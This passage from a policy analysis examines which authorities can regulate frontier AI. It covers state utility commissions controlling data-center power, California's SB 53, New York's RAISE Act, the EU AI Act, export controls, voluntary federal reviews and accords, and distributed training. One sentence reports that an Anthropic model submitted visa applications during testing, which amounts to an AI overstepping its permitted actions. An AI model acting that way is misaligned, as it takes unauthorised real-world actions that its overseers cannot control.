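The US Supreme Court rejected that reading for the federal power regulator in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). The NAACP had asked the commission, which FERC later replaced, to ban employment discrimination by the companies it regulated. The court held that "public interest" must be read according to the purpose of the law that contains it, which here was a plentiful supply of energy at fair prices, so the commission had no general power to pursue other worthy goals. It could consider discrimination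 only through its effect on rates, for example by refusing to let a utility pass on to customers the cost of losing a discrimination case.

The ruling doesn't bind state courts interpreting state laws, but it is a natural starting point for them. Virginia's commission has already argued that it doesn't regulate end-use customers such as data centers. A commission that refused electricity to a customer because of what it computes would also have to explain why this didn't violate the utility's duty to serve everyone in its territory on equal terms.

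By the same reasoning, a commission could probably ask about AI where the answer affects bills. If a court or regulator ordered a company to stop training at a campus, the company might default on its minimum payments and leave other customers with the cost of the plants. A commission setting collateral could reasonably ask how likely such an order is and whether the contract would still require payment. It would learn something about the company's AI business, but it could respond only by changing the collateral.

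Texas shows how these limits work in practice. When Abbott announced the audit, Webb reported doubts about whether the commission could make data centers answer without new rules. Foley & Lardner warned that formal rulemaking could significantly delay the audit. ERCOT avoided most of the problem by relying on eligibility rules it had already written. If Abbott had asked about model testing, ERCOT would have had no existing rule to rely on, and a developer would have had a strong case for refusing to answer.

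### Proposals to link power to AI policy

Legislatures don't share these limits, because they can change a commission's powers. A state could add one paragraph to a law like Senate Bill 6 to require anyone who connects more than 75 megawatts to declare that the AI developers using the site comply with the state's safety rules. The commission would then have a clear mandate, although a company could still challenge the law on federal grounds.

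Most proposals that connect data centers with AI policy have come from politicians seeking federal legislation. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers, partly to give lawmakers time to catch up with AI. His proposal would halt construction to slow AI as a whole, without setting requirements for particular models.

In August 2026 Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, then running for the US Senate, proposed making data center operators criminally liable if they create chatbots that undermine children's safety, according to Inside Climate News. He also wanted to ban Chinese technology from the power supply of American data centers. His chatbot proposal would hold a site's operator responsible for an AI system's behavior, which no state's power rules do. But many operators only rent out space or chips, so a law limited to those who create chatbots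 would miss them. Prosecutors would enforce such a law, so it wouldn't depend on the site's power connection.

New York's safety law for frontier models is separate from its halt on new data centers. The state is now writing the development rules that will replace the halt, and it could ask applicants whether the site's users comply with the safety law. When its legislature meets in January, Texas could also set conditions on AI use at data centers. Abbott's plans for the session, as DLA Piper lists them, include water-efficient cooling, public reporting of electricity and water use, protections for neighbors and the repeal of some tax exemptions, but none concerns what the chips are used for.

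## The case that authority over frontier AI lies elsewhere

A utility commission can decide when a data center campus gets power, but not which tests a company runs before it releases a model. Governments are starting to set rules for that testing, and most of these rules would apply unchanged if the company moved its chips to another state. On this view, authority over frontier AI belongs to governments with jurisdiction over the developer, the market where it sells or the chips.

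### What the laws attach to

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. All covered companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and give the state summaries of the risks they find in models they use only internally.

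SB 53 applies regardless of where the chips are, so a company that trains in Indiana must file the same reports with California as one that trains in San Jose. It also stops California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, so a county that approves a frontier campus cannot regulate how the developer manages that risk.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Under that wording, a single New York customer would bring a model under the law, just as a campus in the state would.

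The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order it off the market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. But a company can avoid most of this by not offering the model in the EU, and the act largely leaves out models used only within the company.

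Under US export controls, a company needs a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China and certain other destinations. This applies even to chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology. A license can include conditions on security and on who uses the chips, which gives the US government some control over data centers in other countries. The controls don't affect chips that stay in the United States. In January 2025 the Commerce Department also issued a rule restricting exports of the most advanced models, but it announced in May that it would drop the rule, days before companies had to comply.

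### Federal leverage without a federal law

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so the federal government relies mostly on agreements and its power as a customer. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). Developers can choose whether to take part, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

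Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's AI center, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Outsiders know little about how the review of these models works, and in September 2026 a group of advocates asked the president to publish the confidential framework behind it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

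The White House then signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord's terms on internal controls, audits and board oversight are voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the vice president praising cooperation with AI companies as an alternative to regulating them.

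The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines that the companies had accepted. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

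The auditors have no deadline to finish. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which provide the campuses at New Carlisle, Mount Pleasant and Abilene, have not signed the accord. It therefore covers Anthropic and OpenAI wherever they train, but imposes no duties on their landlords.

The federal government also learns things about models that no host could. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. A utility that supplied the campus would have seen nothing unusual in its power use. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the incident prompted the first action of the administration's AI task force, which told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

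The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after negotiations failed over military use of the company's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The label restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

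A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2 to 1 on September 25, although a judge in San Francisco had found a parallel designation unlawful in August. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

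The designation has not stopped Anthropic from training models or selling them to anyone else. Its $200 million Pentagon contract, signed in July 2025, is worth less than five days of the $1.25 billion a month it agreed to pay SpaceX for computing. The Pentagon's leverage is larger than the contract, because a defense contractor may stop using Claude altogether rather than remove it only from its military work. The Pentagon also has other suppliers. Eight AI companies agreed in May to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI and national security.

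A general power to block a dangerous model would almost certainly need a new law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November for legislation that would let the government block risky training. A narrower draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress would have required the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Either version would give the power to the federal government, regardless of where the campus was.

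### The fight over state AI laws

Federal politicians have also tried to override state laws on AI, which could cancel both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft legislation to replace them. He told the advisers not to override state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The White House later proposed a national framework that would preempt state AI laws, but it had not become law as of July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

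The most detailed attempt in Congress came on June 4, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. It would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies laws related to AI development. In return, the bill would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

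The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its legal argument is strong, because an executive order cannot cancel a state law unless Congress has given the president that power. Congress could cancel these laws itself. Democrats will control both houses from January, which Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

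If Congress suspended state laws on AI development, California and New York would lose their direct authority over developers, while Ohio's tariff and Texas's connection rules would probably survive because they concern electricity. Host states could therefore become more important. But a state that made a power connection depend on model testing would be regulating AI development, and a court might well strike down that condition. The state could then still delay a campus, but it could not demand anything about the models in exchange.

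### Training in more than one place

A host has the most power over a model when the developer has to train it on one campus. Developers have already moved away from single-campus training. Slides by Kryś and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) defines distributed training as training that one central entity coordinates across physically distant pools of computing, and distinguishes it from decentralized training, in which several parties contribute the computing.

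Distributed training weakens the authority of places that host data centers much more than that of California or the EU, which can still regulate a developer that doesn't depend on any single data center.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) describes what a 10-gigawatt distributed training run would need. The hypothetical run uses 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, linked by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. Every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch of data. The sites then exchange and average the adjustments they have calculated, and update their copies before starting the next batch.

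The exchange is what could slow the run down. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and at two bytes each the adjustments come to about 1.15 petabits. The fiber carries 6 petabits per second, and a signal takes 0.024 seconds to cross the network:

**time per exchange = 0.024 + (1.15 ÷ 6) ≈ 0.22 seconds**

A batch takes about 5 seconds to process, so the exchange adds less than 5 percent to that time. A 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

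In this design the sites update together, so one closed site could hold up the others until engineers reassigned its work. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a method that avoids the wait. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and sends its changes in the background to a central program, which combines them as soon as enough groups have reported. The run then continues without the others. Google designed this for hardware failures, but a campus that lost power would affect the run in the same way.

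The team simulated 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year. With all the chips in one group, the cluster spent 40 percent of its time on useful work, even with software that could drop failed sections. With the chips split into 16 groups, it spent 86 percent. The real experiments used thousands of chips, so the results for millions come only from simulation.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 technical guide, reports a test in which the same method was used to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The links carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, but the model matched the quality of one trained in a single data center. This is good evidence that the method works over long distances, though frontier models are many times larger.

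Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Google and others are connecting gigawatt-scale data centers, which could let them split a 10-gigawatt training run into ten parts. Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies, according to an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Google trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centers, though Transformer notes that it is unclear how many it used or how far apart they were.

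Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus when they can get it. Training across several sites depends on long network links that sometimes fail, and it requires more complex software and permits from more governments. A developer that spreads its training over ten states reduces each state's power over it but has to satisfy all ten. It may have to use several sites anyway, because Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, and few places could supply that much to a single site.

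### Copying and running a finished model

Once training ends, the model is a set of files. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, which take up about 4 terabytes at two bytes each. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them to another state in 53 minutes. Epoch AI's hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model would take 32 hours on the same connection, and far less on the fiber between large data centers.

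Developers also save copies of a model during training, so if the power failed suddenly, they would lose only the work done since the last copy. A company worried about theft may limit how quickly anyone can move these files off a campus, but it sets those limits itself. A court could order the company not to move the files, though it would be using its authority over the company rather than the building.

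Running a model for customers is even easier to spread across sites than training, because each request is separate. A developer can run copies wherever it has suitable chips, and if one campus closes, the developer can send its requests to the others. Customers might notice slower service or higher prices, but the model would remain available.

### One model and six governments

Suppose a developer based in San Francisco earns $2 billion a year and sells its models throughout the United States and Europe. It plans to train a new model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to come under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules for systemic risk. The developer has a 600-megawatt campus running in Ohio and a 400-megawatt campus in Texas that needs only final approval to draw power. The training run would take 100 days using both campuses.

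Texas now pauses approvals for 136 days, as it did from August 3 to this month's commission meeting. If the developer could train only in Texas, the model would be 136 days late. Instead it starts in Ohio. By the time the Texas campus opens, the Ohio campus has done 82 percent of the work, and the two finish the rest in 18 days. The model is about 54 days late:

**days lost = host's share of the computing × length of the pause = 0.4 × 136 ≈ 54**

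The formula works as long as the pause ends before the other campuses could finish the run alone, which would take them 167 days here. If the developer had spread the run evenly over 23 sites, a 136-day pause at one of them would delay the run by about five days.

The table shows what each government could do about this model. The last column is a rough estimate based on the figures above and the time it takes to build a power line.

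| Government | Can learn | Can delay | Can require | Can stop | Time to work around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (headquarters) | Safety plans; incidents within 15 days | Nothing directly | A published safety plan | Nothing directly; fines of up to $1 million per violation | No practical way while it does business there |
| New York (market) | Incidents within 72 hours, from 2027 | Nothing directly | A similar plan | Nothing directly; fines | No practical way while it sells there |
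| Ohio (running campus) | Megawatts, contract and credit | Expansion | Minimum payments and collateral | Power, if the bills go unpaid | Hours to copy the model; years to replace 600 MW |
| Texas (campus awaiting power) | Ownership, land, permits and water use | Opening | Deposits, electrical models and cutoff equipment | The connection | 54 extra days for this run; 2 to 6.5 years if it needs a new line elsewhere |
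| Federal government | The model before release, if the developer agrees | Chip shipments to foreign campuses | Terms in its own contracts | Its own purchases; some chip exports | No time for a voluntary review; lost federal sales may be permanent |
| European Union (market) | Test results, incidents and the model itself | Release in Europe | Testing and risk reduction | Sales in Europe | A day to withhold the model, at the cost of European revenue |

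California and New York will know a fair amount about the model, but they can't stop its training. The EU comes closest to having both the information and the power to intervene, though only over its own market. Moving the headquarters to Nevada wouldn't free the developer from SB 53, because the law's duties don't depend on where the company is based.

California has the stronger claim to authority over the developer, but Texas can do it more financial damage. At BloombergNEF's estimate of about $300 million per gigawatt, the pause for the Texas audit would cost the 400-megawatt campus about $120 million, as much as 120 maximum fines under SB 53.

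### When a delay can't be made good

The 54-day figure assumes that the Ohio campus is otherwise idle. A developer short of computing would already be using the campus to serve customers or run experiments, and would have to interrupt that work. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on national control of AI systems, argues more generally that computing cannot move freely because it needs power, cooling and fast, reliable connections.

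The developer could rent substitute capacity. Renting 400 megawatts for 136 days would cost about $1.8 billion at the $12 billion a year per gigawatt that SemiAnalysis estimates, or about $7.5 billion at the highest price it reports for immediate capacity, $50 billion a year per gigawatt. A company earning $2 billion a year couldn't easily pay either amount, so it would probably have to accept the delay.

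Even a short delay matters if rival developers are only a few months apart, or if officials need time to act. If Congress were about to vote on a power to block models, or federal reviewers had found something alarming in a model that its developer wanted to scale up, a governor who held up a campus for four months could give them that time. Overlapping pauses, like those in New York and Texas, would have more effect. If hosts with half of a developer's capacity paused for 136 days, a 100-day training run would finish about 68 days late.

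This reply is weak because the developer decides which work to give up. If it values the new model most, it will move the training run to the chips it still has and cut experiments or service to customers. The host would then have delayed the company's least valuable work. A host can delay the frontier run only if the run needs nearly all the developer's computing capacity, or if the paused campus is the only one large enough for it.

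Host states also have a timing problem, because a pause on new connections mostly affects models the developer will train later rather than the one in training. To use a delay well, a governor would need to know that a particular model was dangerous, but SB 53 sends incident reports to California's emergency office, not to the states that host the campuses. The federal task force is better placed because it hears from developers directly and could ask a governor to hold a campus back. But the same administration sided with xAI against an attempt to shut down its turbines, so it may be more likely to ask a state to speed a campus up.

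### Campuses abroad

A foreign government that hosts a campus has more formal power than Ohio does. It can write criminal penalties for AI developers or seize the building, and no federal government can override its laws. Whether this power gives it authority over the models depends on who runs the campus and who made the chips.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected 775 data center projects outside the United States, announced up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share of investment was 56 percent. The 48 percent figure is probably too low, because projects with no identified operator make up 36 percent of the investment. US companies account for about three-quarters of the investment in projects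 with a known operator.

Governments can claim authority over activities on their own territory and over what their companies do abroad. The United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The US government could likewise order an American operator to keep records of who uses a foreign data center campus, or to cut off a customer. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates.

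*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three levels of sovereignty over AI computing: where the data centers are, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies supply the chips. The paper examined nine large cloud providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these had AI chips in 132 cloud regions across 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries also had providers of their own. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, an American company.

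Brazil, for example, is the only South American country in the census that hosts AI chips in the public cloud. It can regulate the buildings and cut their power, but it doesn't qualify at the second level. The census counts cloud regions rather than chips and leaves out campuses that companies build for their own use, so it shows which countries have some computing but not how much they have. It probably understates the American lead. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States has 54 percent of the world's capacity, though it has only 26 of the 132 regions.

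A host country can try to improve its position by playing American suppliers against Chinese ones, since both have cloud data centers around the world. *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2025) examines this global presence. A country can also buy "sovereign" cloud services that keep data and operations at home, but a Stanford HAI issue brief finds that the versions American companies sell often rearrange a country's dependence on them. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act takes a more direct approach. According to Tech Policy Press, it sets four tiers of European ownership and location requirements and aims to keep foreign providers from running infrastructure for sensitive work.

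Most American host states are in Brazil's position. Meta's New Albany campus, for example, is in Ohio, but Meta is a California company. Ohio could not easily copy the EU's solution, because the US Constitution generally prevents a state from favoring its own companies over out-of-state ones.
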